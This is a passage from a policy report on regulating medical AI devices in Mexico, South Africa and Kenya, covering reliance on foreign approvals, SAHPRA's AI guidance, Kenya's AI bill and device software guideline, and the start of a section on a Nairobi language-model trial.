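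Some of the rules work against each other. The ministry wants AI to go first to clinics whose patients have little access to specialists, but it bans systems that rely exclusively on analogue or non-standardised manual inputs. The ban might cover a program that reads phone photographs of X-ray film, and the clinics that still use film are often the ones with no radiologist. Hospitals must report serious adverse events to COFEPRIS within 72 hours, but the guideline's glossary defines an adverse incident as one with conclusive proof that the device caused it. A hospital would rarely have that proof within three days of a wrong suggestion.

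### Foreign approvals in Mexico

Mexico also uses reliance, which South Africa has taken further. A device with a foreign approval must still be registered with COFEPRIS, but it can go through a shorter procedure that accepts the foreign regulator's documents in place of some or all of the supporting studies. According to rapath, the review can take 30 working days.

The guideline names the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the British regulator, MHRA, as reference regulators. The EMA is an odd choice because medical devices in Europe are certified by notified bodies, not the EMA. Taken literally, the list would exclude software with an ordinary European certificate from the shortcut, although rapath expects the route to accept such certificates. COFEPRIS can add authorities to the list by a reasoned decision.

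The version used in Mexico must match the one the foreign regulator approved, and the company has to document this. Fixed software can meet this requirement, but a program that keeps learning after approval soon stops matching the approved version. Hospitals can treat an update as major for their own purposes even if the maker calls it minor. Because foreign documents can replace the studies for registration, the hospital that buys the product may be left to validate it on Mexican patients.

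COFEPRIS is moving towards lighter checks before sale. Its commissioner told an industry forum that regulation would rely more on trust and on surveillance after registration, and El Economista reports new rules from November. This makes patients more dependent on hospitals to monitor AI.

### Evidence from practice

There is very little evidence on how either system works. COFEPRIS does not seem to publish a count of the AI products it has registered, so its total can't be compared with Brazil's 500 or more software registrations. Neither COFEPRIS nor Peru's Secretariat appears to have disclosed how many of its staff can assess medical AI. No published study seems to examine whether public hospitals in either country follow the new rules. Hiperderecho's assessment dates from October 2025, before Peru's duties applied, so it covers only the text of the rules.

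The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, or OPS in Spanish) has concentrated on tools that governments can apply themselves. OPS's *Inteligencia Artificial en Salud Pública* (2024) is a kit for judging whether a country is ready for AI projects in public health. The June 2026 toolkit from OPS (2026) covers the workforce, data quality, funding and monitoring, among other subjects. A companion tool, AI-GUARD, helps officials decide whether and how to go ahead with a single project (OPS (2026)). PAHO does not seem to have published an assessment of Peru's regulation or Mexico's guideline, or results from using these tools in either country.

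Mexico's guideline could produce some data. Every institution has to send the ministry an annual report on how its AI systems perform and the year's adverse events, and the ministry has to combine these reports into a national overview. The first reports should come in 2027, if hospitals accept that the guideline is binding.

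## South Africa: relying on approvals granted abroad

South Africa does not yet register medical devices, so a foreign approval is often the only outside check on riskier devices before clinics use them. In Mexico, by contrast, a foreign approval shortens the path to local registration. The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) applied reliance on foreign approvals to AI devices in September 2025, then issued a guideline on reliance for all devices.

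### Licensed companies, unregistered devices

Until 2017, South Africa regulated only devices that emit radiation or electromagnetic energy. An amendment to the Medicines Act then gave SAHPRA power over all medical devices, including software. The Department of Health's *Regulations relating to Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices (IVDS)* (2016) set out how to classify and register them. However, a company has to register a device only after SAHPRA issues a "call-up notice" for that device or its class. In February 2018, SAHPRA drew up a plan for issuing these notices, *Medical Device Registration Call-up* (2018). By November 2025 it had issued none, according to *2025 Recap* (Richards, 2025), a review by the law firm ENS.

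This does not seem to have changed in 2026. Slides that SAHPRA's Lydia Motlogelwa presented in January list market authorisation as "not started" (Motlogelwa (2026), in *Medical Device Regulatory*). SAHPRA's list of device communications has no call-up notice up to April, and no later one has been found. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Registration Feasibility Study report* (2026), published on 31 March, covers a trial run of the registration process.

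For now, SAHPRA licenses companies, each of which lists the devices it imports or makes. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* reports over 2,500 licence holders and over 200,000 different devices in use. By April 2028, manufacturers and importers must also have a certificate for ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies. The certificate shows that a company has proper procedures for design, complaints and recalls, but not that its software can read an X-ray.

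Patients may not realise how little this covers. Kirsten de Klerk, who chairs the patient group SA Diabetes Advocacy, told a webinar that many people assume any device on sale has passed tests. She said members had described life-threatening situations after inaccurate readings from glucose monitors. In emergencies, SAHPRA has checked some products individually, such as tests for COVID-19 and mpox.

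For its trial run of registration, SAHPRA wanted only 32 products for HIV and tuberculosis, half of them made locally, and its plans included X-ray devices for tuberculosis screening. Richards reports that SAHPRA had received 22 products from 15 companies by October 2025. SAHPRA left the assessment of safety and performance to accredited private bodies, much as European governments leave it to notified bodies. A pilot call-up for class D, the highest risk class, is supposed to come next, so software in class C will probably wait longer.

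### What SAHPRA asks of AI devices

SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (26 September 2025) is a communication to industry, not a regulation, and applies existing device law to AI. In it, SAHPRA acknowledges that formal pathways for AI devices do not exist yet, but states that every AI device needs SAHPRA's authorisation before it is used in South Africa. Without product registration, the only authorisation a company can get is a licence for itself that lists the device.

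South Africa uses the usual device classes, A to D. SAHPRA expects software that directly drives or influences clinical decisions to be in class C or D if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient. The word "influences" covers software whose advice a doctor has to confirm. A program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis would therefore probably be in class C or above, while Vietnam could put the same program in class B. The maker or importer proposes a class and gives reasons, and SAHPRA makes the final decision.

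Besides ISO 13485, SAHPRA refers to two other international standards on how companies build the software. ISO 14971 covers identifying and reducing a device's risks, and IEC 62304 covers managing software from design through to updates. Makers should also be ready to submit a technical file that explains the algorithm's purpose, logic, inputs and outputs, and gives its results on validation data.

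The clinical evidence should come from test data that the maker did not use for training, and from patients and clinics like those the tool is meant for. Where relevant, the maker should report results separately by sex, age and ethnicity. For a device trained on foreign data, SAHPRA also asks the question that matters most for an importing country: "does it perform equally well on local populations?"

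This is a better question than the one Brazil's regulator asks, which mainly requires a maker to justify its choice of data. But SAHPRA does not require a South African study. A maker has to justify gaps in its data and reduce the risk, and SAHPRA gives labelling and duties after sale as examples of how. A company could plausibly meet this requirement by warning in the instructions that nobody has tested the program on people with HIV. Mexico's health ministry is stricter on paper, because it wants high-risk systems validated on data representative of the Mexican patients who will use them.

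Once a device is in use, SAHPRA expects the maker to keep checking it. The maker might periodically compare a sample of the program's answers with confirmed diagnoses, follow what happened to patients, and count how often clinicians rejected the program's suggestions. Companies must report incidents in which the software contributed or could have contributed to harm, including a misdiagnosis that delayed treatment. They should also encourage health workers to report odd behaviour that has harmed nobody. SAHPRA's June 2026 notice, *Contact Details for Guideline No. SAHPGL-MD-03 Medical Device vigilance*, also requires licence holders to report certain corrective actions on devices already in the field.

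These duties apply to companies. A clinic that buys the program does not have to record its results, so the maker may struggle to get the confirmed diagnoses it needs for comparison.

### Chatbots and software that changes

SAHPRA advises companies to lock the version of an algorithm at approval and to update it only through a controlled process. Companies can fix bugs under their own quality system, but they must tell SAHPRA about changes that could affect safety or performance, and major updates will probably need a review. The FDA lets a maker describe changes in advance and then make them without a new application. SAHPRA is waiting for international guidance before it adopts a formal version of this approach, but it wants companies that expect to update a model to prepare a plan for the changes and get SAHPRA's approval.

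SAHPRA is also unusually frank about the difficulties with generative AI. It notes that the same question can produce different answers, developers keep their training data secret, and no test can cover every possible reply. A suitable instruction prompt can be enough to make a general language model a medical device, and the company must then limit the model to its declared purpose. SAHPRA knew of no supplier that had met the documentation requirements for a third-party model inside a medical product.

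SAHPRA still classifies such products by the harm they could do and puts them through the same process as other AI devices. A company that cannot meet a standard requirement should ask SAHPRA whether the best available information is enough. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it leaves the most important decisions to case-by-case talks with no published threshold.

### Who commented

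The acknowledgements name PATH and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, two international health organisations whose AI experts gave technical advice. Their networks also provided feedback from Roche, Apple, the US National Academy of Medicine, a British centre for research on AI regulation, the Australian regulator, and the British official who leads on AI at the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. SAHPRA's Medical Device Committee reviewed the text.

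The list names no South African hospital, software company or patient group, though it ends with "among others" and so may be incomplete. Their absence would help to explain why the communication follows the international forum's documents so closely and has little on settings such as clinics where only a nurse sees the result.

### Prior approval for the riskier classes

For classes C and D, SAHPRA requires evidence that at least one of six jurisdictions has already approved the device.

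- Australia
- Brazil
- Canada
- Europe, through CE marking (the European certificate) under the current device regulations
- Japan
- The United States

SAHPRA also accepts prequalification by WHO, a check meant mainly to guide purchases by UN agencies and poorer countries. The British and Singaporean regulators are not on the list, although SAHPRA drew on the work of both. Relying on six jurisdictions gives South Africa more choice than Kenya, which has committed to the US regulator in particular.

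The company should submit the basis for the foreign approval along with the certificate. SAHPRA takes the approval into account and can ask for more, or impose further conditions, "to ensure local suitability". Formally, a foreign approval is necessary but not sufficient for a class C or D device.

### Reliance step by step

SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline*, dated 5 November 2025, sets out the reliance procedure. A second guideline with the same title, dated 25 February 2026, covers the same activities under a new document number.

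The 2025 guideline takes its principles from WHO's good reliance practices, under which any regulator, even a strong one, may rely on others without giving up its independence. It should be open about how it uses foreign work, stay within national law and treat similar products alike. Both regulators must also be competent. The foreign one must do sound work, and the one relying on it must be able to make the critical decisions itself. For AI, this means that somebody at SAHPRA has to be able to read a foreign review and notice what it left out.

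Under the guideline, a device is eligible for reliance only if a recognised authority has approved it. Devices without that approval go through a "full evaluation route". For devices that have it, SAHPRA can use four methods of reliance.

| Method | What SAHPRA does | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks that the product and its documents match what the foreign regulator approved | Listing class C and D devices on a company's licence; all registrations |
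| Abridged review | Examines part of the file, especially points particular to the new market | New registrations of devices with a recognised approval |
| Recognition | Accepts another body's decision | Audits of manufacturers under a shared international programme |
| Work sharing | One authority reviews the product, a second checks the review, and they finish it together | Products that go through the African Medicines Agency |

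Only verification for licences affects AI software today, because the other product reviews depend on registration. The manufacturer confirms that the South African product is the same as the one approved abroad and provides the same documents. SAHPRA compares them without evaluating the evidence again. Once the product is on sale, SAHPRA also uses safety information from foreign regulators and WHO.

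### What a foreign approval shows

A foreign approval is evidence about the product, since it usually means that experts have reviewed how the maker built and tested it for a stated purpose and found it acceptable. The depth of review depends on the route, and the FDA's 510(k) route is fairly light. Still, SAHPRA would waste effort by repeating checks such as the review of the software's cybersecurity, since the code is the same in South Africa as in the United States.

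When SAHPRA verifies a product, it confirms that the product matches the one approved abroad, but it does not compare the patients in the two countries. The same program can perform quite differently in each.

The same error rates can produce different results depending on how common a disease is. Suppose a program catches 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease. In a clinic where 10 of 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, it misses one case and flags 108 people, 99 of them wrongly. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have it, the program misses five cases and flags 140 people, 95 of them wrongly. The second clinic might well prefer a more sensitive setting if its laboratory could handle the extra tests, but a foreign approval gives no guidance on that choice.

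Workflow is even harder to check from documents. The verification step does not require anyone to compare the users the foreign regulator had in mind with the nurses who may act on the result in South Africa.

Reliance can also discourage local adjustment. SAHPRA's AI communication gives an example of a change a company might make, which is retraining a model on more local patient data to make it more accurate for certain groups. But the retrained model is no longer the version that the foreign regulator approved, so it could fail the sameness check. A company that wants to avoid this risk will keep the foreign version unchanged. SAHPRA could solve this by treating an approved plan for local retraining as compatible with sameness, though the 2025 guideline does not mention the problem.

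The guideline does cover local conditions in its section on clinical trials, where SAHPRA considers how common a disease is in South Africa and whether a trial represents the population. For registration, the closest equivalent is the part of the abridged review that covers points particular to the new market. SAHPRA could ask about performance on South African patients there.

### What company staff know about AI

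Under the AI communication, an importer's own staff are the first to classify a program and to answer the question about local patients. *Knowledge, Attitudes and Perceptions of the Regulation of Medical Artificial intelligence* (Chetty, 2025), a master's report from the University of the Witwatersrand, gives some idea of how ready they are. Chetty surveyed 106 people online who handle regulatory matters at medical device and other health care companies, and finished the report in March 2025, six months before the AI communication.

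Almost all respondents (99%) said they knew what AI was, and 87% accepted a correct definition of machine learning. Only 46% knew of any medical use of AI, and 24% worked for a company whose devices used it. Asked to pick the greatest regulatory challenges, 69% chose safety and efficacy, 63% data privacy, 57% international harmonisation and 51% the transparency of algorithms. Nearly nine in ten agreed that countries must harmonise their rules on medical AI.

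The survey's weakest result is also the one that looks most damning: in the abstract, 81% of respondents "felt that South Africa lacked adequate regulatory frameworks". Respondents were asked whether South Africa has any laws governing AI in medical devices, and 81% answered no. They were not rating the adequacy of those laws. Their answer is also arguably wrong, since the Medicines Act already counts software as a device, so the figure may show that many staff did not realise the law applied to AI.

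The survey also has more ordinary limits. Chetty recruited a convenience sample through LinkedIn and SAMED, the device industry's association, so people with an interest in AI may be overrepresented. The 78% response rate assumes that exactly 136 people received an invitation, which is hard to know when recruiting on social media. No regulator's reviewers took part as a group, and the questions did not cover testing on local patients or reliance on foreign approvals. Support for harmonisation is also to be expected from people whose companies save money when one file works in several countries.

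Even so, if fewer than half of this group could think of a medical use of AI, many companies will probably rely on the foreign manufacturer to answer SAHPRA's question about South African patients. Staff at companies that already sell AI may well know more. Chetty recommended that SAHPRA write guidelines for medical AI, train regulatory staff and work with foreign authorities. SAHPRA has since written the guidelines.

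### A tool built in South Africa

The prior-approval rule is hardest on local developers, such as one in Cape Town who trains a program on South African X-rays for use in South African clinics. The program might have better local evidence than any competing product, but if it falls into class C or D and has no foreign approval, the developer cannot meet SAHPRA's requirement. The law firm Deneys objects that this forces South African companies to register devices overseas before selling them at home.

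Getting approval abroad first is expensive for a developer whose tool is meant for South Africa, and it can require evidence about the wrong patients. The FDA, for instance, may want results that apply to American patients, so the developer would pay for a study of people who will never use the tool. Brazil may be an easier choice, as a middle-income country whose approvals SAHPRA accepts, but the developer would still need Brazilian approval before the tool could be used on patients in Cape Town.

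The full evaluation route is meant to solve this. As Spotlight describes the plan, a locally accredited body would assess devices that no recognised regulator has approved, and SAHPRA would use its findings to decide. South Africa has six local bodies accredited for ISO 13485, but that qualifies them to audit a company, not to judge its product. According to Motlogelwa, SAHPRA and the national accreditation system were still developing the scheme for reviewing technical files in January 2026. The route is also part of product registration, which has not begun, so for now it seems to be mostly a plan.

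Some developers will be tempted to argue that their software belongs in class B, where SAHPRA does not ask for foreign approval. Others may stay in research projects or sell abroad first. A study for the Localisation Support Fund found that South Africa depends heavily on imported medical technology and makes little of its own (reported in Bizcommunity, *SA’s medtech market imports rose by 80% to meet rising demand*, October 2026). The present rule therefore affects few local companies, but it gives new ones a reason not to start with South African patients.

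### The case for reliance

SAHPRA currently has no system for thoroughly reviewing products itself. If it stopped requiring foreign approval, a class D program could go on sale with only its importer's licence and quality certificate. Requiring approval from at least one competent regulator gives patients considerably more protection than that.

SAHPRA also could not review all of the roughly 200,000 devices itself. In a 2026 account of a meeting with industry, it acknowledged that it lacks capacity, particularly for medical devices. Money is also short. Medical Brief reports that SAHPRA's state funding fell from R146 million in 2021/22 to R137 million in 2023/24, while its income from fees rose from R169 million to R228 million. Its chief executive, Boitumelo Semete, called dependence on the industry's fees risky. Reusing foreign reviews saves the time of staff who are hard to replace and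 gets useful products to patients sooner.

SAHPRA argues in its 2025 guideline that reliance frees regulators for important work that nobody else can do. For AI software, that work would most obviously include finding out how a program performs on South African patients, because the FDA and European notified bodies have no reason to study that. Whether reliance works well for AI thus depends on what SAHPRA does with the time it saves. It already claims the power to demand more evidence of local suitability, but has published no example of using it on an AI device. It could start modestly by asking the maker of every class C or D program for results on a few hundred South African cases, which local developers could supply most easily.

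## Kenya: a proposed AI law, new device guidance and a commitment to the US regulator

In December 2025 Kenya's government promised to rely on approvals from one foreign regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas South Africa accepts approvals from six jurisdictions. Within five months, a senator had introduced an AI bill modelled on European rules, and the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had prepared guidance on medical software based on documents from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. By the second week of December 2026, none of these three measures was clearly in force.

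| Text | Foreign model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Bill (Senate Bill 4 of 2026) | EU AI Act | A committee has advised the Senate not to proceed |
| Guideline on medical device software | The device regulators' forum | Reports disagree on whether it is draft or final |
| Health cooperation framework with the United States | FDA approvals | Void since a High Court ruling on 8 December |

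### What the bill contains

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April. The Senate's official summary, Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), lists four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A new AI Commissioner, heading an independent office, would sort systems by the risk they pose to health, safety, rights, the environment or society. The high tier would cover systems used in critical sectors, with health care named first. These sectors also include agriculture, which has no entry in the EU's list of sensitive uses.

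This tier of Kenya's proposed law would cover more health software than the other laws discussed so far. The EU mostly goes by device class, Peru lists uses such as diagnosis, and Vietnam lists two kinds of robot. In Kenya, a program that reminds patients of their appointments would share a tier with one that reads chest X-rays. A minister would later write detailed criteria and examples, which might narrow the tier, but it is unclear how far a regulation could exclude systems that the law itself includes.

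Both the provider of a high-risk system and the clinic that deploys it would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before use. They would also have to make its decisions traceable and explainable, keep its datasets and documentation, and comply with the data protection law. *Kenya* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bowmans, adds that they would have to keep records of inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years. The digest's list of duties includes robustness and cybersecurity but not accuracy, which the matching article of the EU Act also requires. The list also leaves out reporting serious incidents, although the Commissioner could investigate complaints and monitor systems already in use.

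Some reports describe a stricter bill than the Senate's digest does. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* quotes a clause that bars anyone from developing, deploying or operating a high-risk system "without the approval of the commission", with up to three years in prison. The digest has no approval requirement. It describes an offence of deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment or safeguards, and the longest prison term is two years. It also refers to a commissioner, not a commission, so the quoted clause probably comes from a different draft. Under the Senate's version, a clinic would assess a tool itself and could then start using it without a permit. The Commissioner would review the assessments only for public-sector systems, and could audit the rest.

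The maximum fine for skipping the assessment would be five million shillings, about $38,000. Failing to tell users what a system does would carry up to one million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. These penalties would affect small organisations more, because the fine would be negligible for a large foreign software company, while the director of a small Nairobi clinic would face the same prison term.

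The bill has not advanced since April. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament, showed it awaiting its second reading in August, with no recorded vote. In October a Senate committee rejected it over the penalties and compliance rules, according to Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026). According to the latest report, Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026), dated 4 December, the committee advised the Senate to wait until Kenya has a national AI policy. This recommendation does not formally end the bill. But even if the Senate ignored the recommendation, the National Assembly would also have to consider the bill, because it affects county governments, which run most public health services.

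### A survey of 22 professionals

The Pan African Health Informatics Association (HELINA) sent the Senate a memorandum on the bill, with a survey of 22 clinicians, developers, researchers and others who work in health. HELINA's *Kenya's Health Sector Calls for Smarter AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 68% opposed classing all health AI as high-risk. Half found the compliance requirements too heavy for small or early-stage Kenyan developers.

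The 68% is 15 of the 22 respondents. Even if HELINA had drawn them at random from the whole health sector, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 85%, so the survey can't establish that most of the sector is opposed. The sample is also unlikely to be random. HELINA worked through a community of practice for AI in health, whose members presumably use AI more than most of their colleagues, and some respondents develop the products that the bill would regulate. HELINA also takes the 64% who use AI tools at work as confirmation that AI is already widespread in Kenyan health care, but that is only 14 people, too few to show this.

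Of the respondents, 68% thought the bill had the right intentions but needed significant revision. The same share said that patients lack adequate information and recourse when AI contributes to their care.

Their main objection, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that an appointment reminder can do far less harm than a diagnostic program, and a regulator that has to supervise both will have less time for the diagnostic program. Brazil's medical council puts appointment booking in its lowest risk level for this reason. HELINA asked the Senate for risk tiers within health care, stronger rights for patients to know when AI is involved, and health expertise in the Commissioner's office. The bill's advisory committee has seats for the ICT ministry, the data protection office, the science commission, the county governors and civil society, but none reserved for health.

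HELINA also wants a regulatory sandbox to be the default route for health tools built in Kenya. That would help the kind of local developer whom South Africa's rules send abroad for approval. But Kenyan patients would more often encounter local tools at an earlier stage of testing than foreign ones, so the sandbox would need a firm limit on how many patients a tool could reach.

### The Board's guideline on medical software

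Reports disagree about the status of the Pharmacy and Poisons Board's guideline. The Kenyan newspaper The Star reports that it has been published and that its requirements now apply. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) described it as draft guidance on 16 April, and the Board was still drafting it on 6 May, according to *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026). The Board may have published a draft for comment that The Star mistook for the final text, or it may have finished the guideline after May. Neither The Star nor Ouma gives an effective date. Until the Board clarifies the guideline's status, companies would be wise to treat the text as a good guide to what reviewers will ask for, but not as binding.

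The guideline covers software inside machines, such as heart monitors, and software that is a medical device in its own right, such as a program that looks for breast cancer in scans. It excludes most exercise, sleep and diet apps. The level of scrutiny depends on the software's intended use, the significance of the information it provides and the severity of the condition. The international forum's grid uses the last two factors as its axes. Kenya's device classes run from A to D, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide, so the Board has to match the grid to those four classes, as Mexico's health ministry did with its three. Neither news report includes this conversion.

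Makers have to show that the software's output is medically meaningful, and can use published literature, comparable technologies or new studies to do so. Literature will often be foreign. For AI, Ouma lists these further requirements:

- representative datasets, with training and test data kept apart
- results for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity
- records that link each version of the software to its data and its clinical outputs
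- for software that keeps learning, a description of how it will change and a way to return to an earlier version
- reports to the Board every year for as long as the product is in use

Kenya's yearly reports on AI would come from the manufacturers, whereas Mexico's come from hospitals. Manufacturers have more staff to write the reports but see less of what happens to patients.

The most distinctive part is the call for Kenyan training data. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the Board's work on devices, told The Star that AI tools need training on data from the Kenyan population. It is unclear how strictly the Board means this. The newspaper reports that the Board is "asking" developers to do it, while Ouma mentions only "representative" data, a word from the forum's principles. Under that wording, a maker could argue that X-rays from Uganda are representative enough.

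Training a model on Kenyan data also does not establish that it works for Kenyan patients. A model trained on a few thousand Kenyan images could still do badly in a clinic with an old X-ray machine, while one trained on none might do well there. A local test would show the Board more directly whether a tool works in Kenya, and would usually cost the maker less than retraining.

Developers must also show that they store collected data in Kenya and do not share it with third parties. A product that sends a patient's notes to a large language model on a foreign company's servers would have trouble meeting either condition. Many current products work this way, so the guideline's strictest rule for language models may concern privacy rather than the quality of the medical advice.

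Wairimu said that the Board has hired people with technical expertise and is hiring more, but gave no numbers.

### What Kenya promised the United States

The U.S. and Kenyan governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025), a five-year health agreement signed in Washington on 4 December 2025, mostly funds work on HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and disease surveillance. The United States was to contribute $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. The commitment on the FDA is a single paragraph, under which Kenya "intends to apply reliance principles" by 31 December 2026 when it recognises FDA approvals and emergency authorisations, using them as a basis for authorising the same products in Kenya.

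For routine products, the agreement makes an FDA decision "a basis" for a Kenyan one, subject to a check that the product is the same and to the Board's own review processes. When the text came out, Muchangi (2025), in *Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approvals*, overstated this by reporting that FDA authorisation alone would be enough, though the article also quotes the reference to the Board's review processes. The agreement uses the stronger wording, "a sufficient basis", only for products for responding to an outbreak, and Kenyan legislation still applies to those.

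The paragraph covers medicines, vaccines, biological products, diagnostics and "other health-related innovations", but does not name software or medical devices. A program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis might count as a diagnostic, but because the text focuses so much on laboratories, the word more naturally means tests on blood or sputum. The program would fit more easily under "innovations", which is broad enough to include almost anything.

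The word "approvals" is also ambiguous. The FDA uses it for its most demanding review of devices, but most AI devices reach the US market through the lighter 510(k) clearance, so a strict reading of the promise would exclude nearly all of them. Officials would probably have read it more broadly, since one aim of the US global health strategy is to get other countries to recognise products that the FDA has passed.

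The sameness check also conflicts with the Board's guideline. If a US company retrained its X-ray reader on Kenyan images, as the Board would like, the result would no longer be the version the FDA cleared. South Africa's reliance rules have the same flaw. In Kenya the two demands come from different documents, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

Before the 2025 agreement, the FDA and the Board signed a confidentiality agreement in March 2024 and a statement of commitment that June, according to Muchangi. Another document, the FDA's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, binds the FDA to protect what the Board's device unit shares with it. Reliance depends more on what the FDA shares with the Board, because a Kenyan reviewer would need the FDA's assessment to see which patients and users it covered. The 2025 agreement included plans for exchanges between the two regulators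 and training for Kenyan staff. Kenya does not seem to have issued any rule that carries out the FDA paragraph.

Senator Okiya Omtatah and a consumer federation challenged the agreement, and the High Court suspended it in December 2025, according to JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US*. The Court of Appeal let it go ahead in May 2026. In reasons published in October, the appeal judges found that interrupting treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria could lead to deaths, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional.

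On 8 December Justice Patricia Nyaundi decided that it was not. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, and that the judge refused to suspend the ruling for 30 days. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from the health rights group KELIN, adds that the agreement and a related one on data sharing were void immediately. The two governments had written into the framework that it created no legal obligations, but the judge treated it as a binding bilateral agreement.

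So the promise lapsed about three weeks before its deadline, though the government may still appeal. The ruling does not stop the Board from relying on FDA decisions on its own initiative. MedDeviceGuide lists reliance among the Board's existing routes for registering devices, and the court objected to how the government made the agreement, not to reliance itself. The need for reliance also remains, as Muchangi reports that the Board took about 341 days in 2022 to review generic medicines that the World Health Organization had already checked.

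### Which body decides on a tool

The Parliament of Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023), in force since 2 November 2023, created the Digital Health Agency. The agency runs the national health information system, has custody of all health data and certifies digital health products "based on best practices and standards". Those standards mainly concern whether systems can exchange data securely, and the Act does not require a check that a program's diagnoses are right.

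| Body | Question it answers | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Is software with a medical purpose safe and accurate enough to sell? | Device rules; the software guideline, once its status is clear |
| Digital Health Agency | Does the tool meet national standards and connect to the national system? | Digital Health Act 2023 |
| Data Protection Commissioner | Is the use of patients' data lawful? | Data Protection Act 2019 |
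| AI Commissioner | Which risk tier is the tool in, and has anyone assessed it? | The bill |

For a program that reads chest X-rays, the Board would make the medical decision, and the Agency would be involved when a hospital wanted to connect the program to patients' records. The AI Commissioner would add a second risk assessment with its own criteria. The Commissioner could avoid this duplication by delegating the assessment to the Board, since the bill allows any of the Commissioner's powers to be delegated to a regulator created by an Act of Parliament. But delegation would be optional, and the Board's registration is not described in the digest as a substitute for the risk assessment.

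The division works less well for the government's own software. Under the US agreement, the two governments planned to add machine-learning advice on diagnosis and treatment to TaifaCare, the state's hospital records system. Kenya intended to install TaifaCare in 8,000 public and faith-based facilities by 2028. The Agency both develops the national system and certifies digital health products, so it could end up certifying its own product. The Board could prevent this by treating the advice function as a medical device. The guideline's definition seems broad enough to include it, but reviewing another government agency's flagship system would take courage.

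The Act may cover apps that tell users what illness they probably have, which device rules in other countries miss. Anyone who provides e-health services must hold a licence as a health care provider or facility, and e-health includes medical services by mobile phone. A company that offers such an app might therefore need a licence, whatever purpose it declares for the app. Brazil's medical council has no such power over companies that sell directly to patients. However, Parliament probably meant to regulate telemedicine by human doctors, and a company would argue that its chatbot only gives information.

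The Act could also make it easier to get the Kenyan data the Board wants. It allows data in the national health data banks to be used for research and innovation, and for assessing the safety and effectiveness of health services. The Agency could use that power to assemble a set of Kenyan X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and the Board could test every imported reader on it. This would be cheaper than asking each company to collect its own cases, and the results would be comparable.

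### Whether Kenya should legislate now

Critics who think the bill comes too early have several complaints. Bowmans points out that businesses cannot tell which tier they are in until the minister writes the criteria, and that the list of high-risk sectors covers many routine uses. The firm also expects the new duties to duplicate data protection law. Techweez (2026) raises a problem that closely fits health start-ups. Many Kenyan developers adapt open models trained abroad and may be unable to document the training because they never had the information. South Africa's regulator knew of no supplier that had documented the training of a third-party model inside a medical product. A rule that local firms cannot meet would leave the market to larger foreign firms, which is the opposite of what most supporters of the bill want.

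Mike Olukoye, a Nairobi technology lawyer, argued to TechCabal for acting now because AI already affects credit, hiring and access to services, and because rules are harder to impose once institutions depend on it. Three petitioners, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, went further in the High Court. According to Nation, they claimed that the government was violating the constitution by deploying high-risk AI without an adequate legal framework, and asked the court to stop the deployment.

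In the resulting order, Judge Edward Muriithi accepted that the case was urgent but refused to halt any AI system before hearing the other side, because the request was so broad. He set a hearing for 19 February 2026, Citizen Digital reports. iAfrica dates the order to 6 February and Nairobi Leo to 5 February. iAfrica mentions the order as background to the bill, which might wrongly suggest that the court had endorsed the petition. No later ruling in the case seems to be public, so the order is evidence only that a judge took the question seriously.

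In health care, the case for delaying the AI bill depends largely on the Board. The petitioners' claim that there is no framework is weaker here than for credit scoring, because diagnostic software needs the device regulator's attention whether or not the bill passes. If the guideline is final and the Board has enough reviewers, patients lose little from a delay, and a later law could leave medical tools to the Board and spare clinics a second assessment. If the guideline is still a draft, a delay leaves both sets of rules unfinished while clinics keep adopting tools, including the kind of language model that researchers have already tested in a trial in Nairobi.

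Waiting is riskier for software that the state runs itself. The bill would have required the Commissioner to review risk assessments for public-sector systems, including those of county governments, and to list high-risk systems in a public register. Without it, nobody outside the health ministry has a clear duty to check the advice that TaifaCare may one day give. The senators could keep those two provisions in a much shorter bill that would need no new criminal offences and would not burden start-ups.

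## The Nairobi trial of a language model in primary care

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county, where clinical officers see most of the patients. Since 2024 its electronic patient record has included AI Consult, a decision support tool that runs on a large language model. Researchers studied the tool in about 40,000 visits and then in a randomised trial. Their results help to test an assumption in many of the borrowed rules, that a system is reasonably safe if a health worker can reject its advice.

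### How AI Consult works

In the first version, a clinical officer clicked a button to ask for advice. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, and that some staff skipped the tool when they felt confident. This makes it less effective as a safety tool, because a second opinion is most useful when a clinician is confident and wrong.

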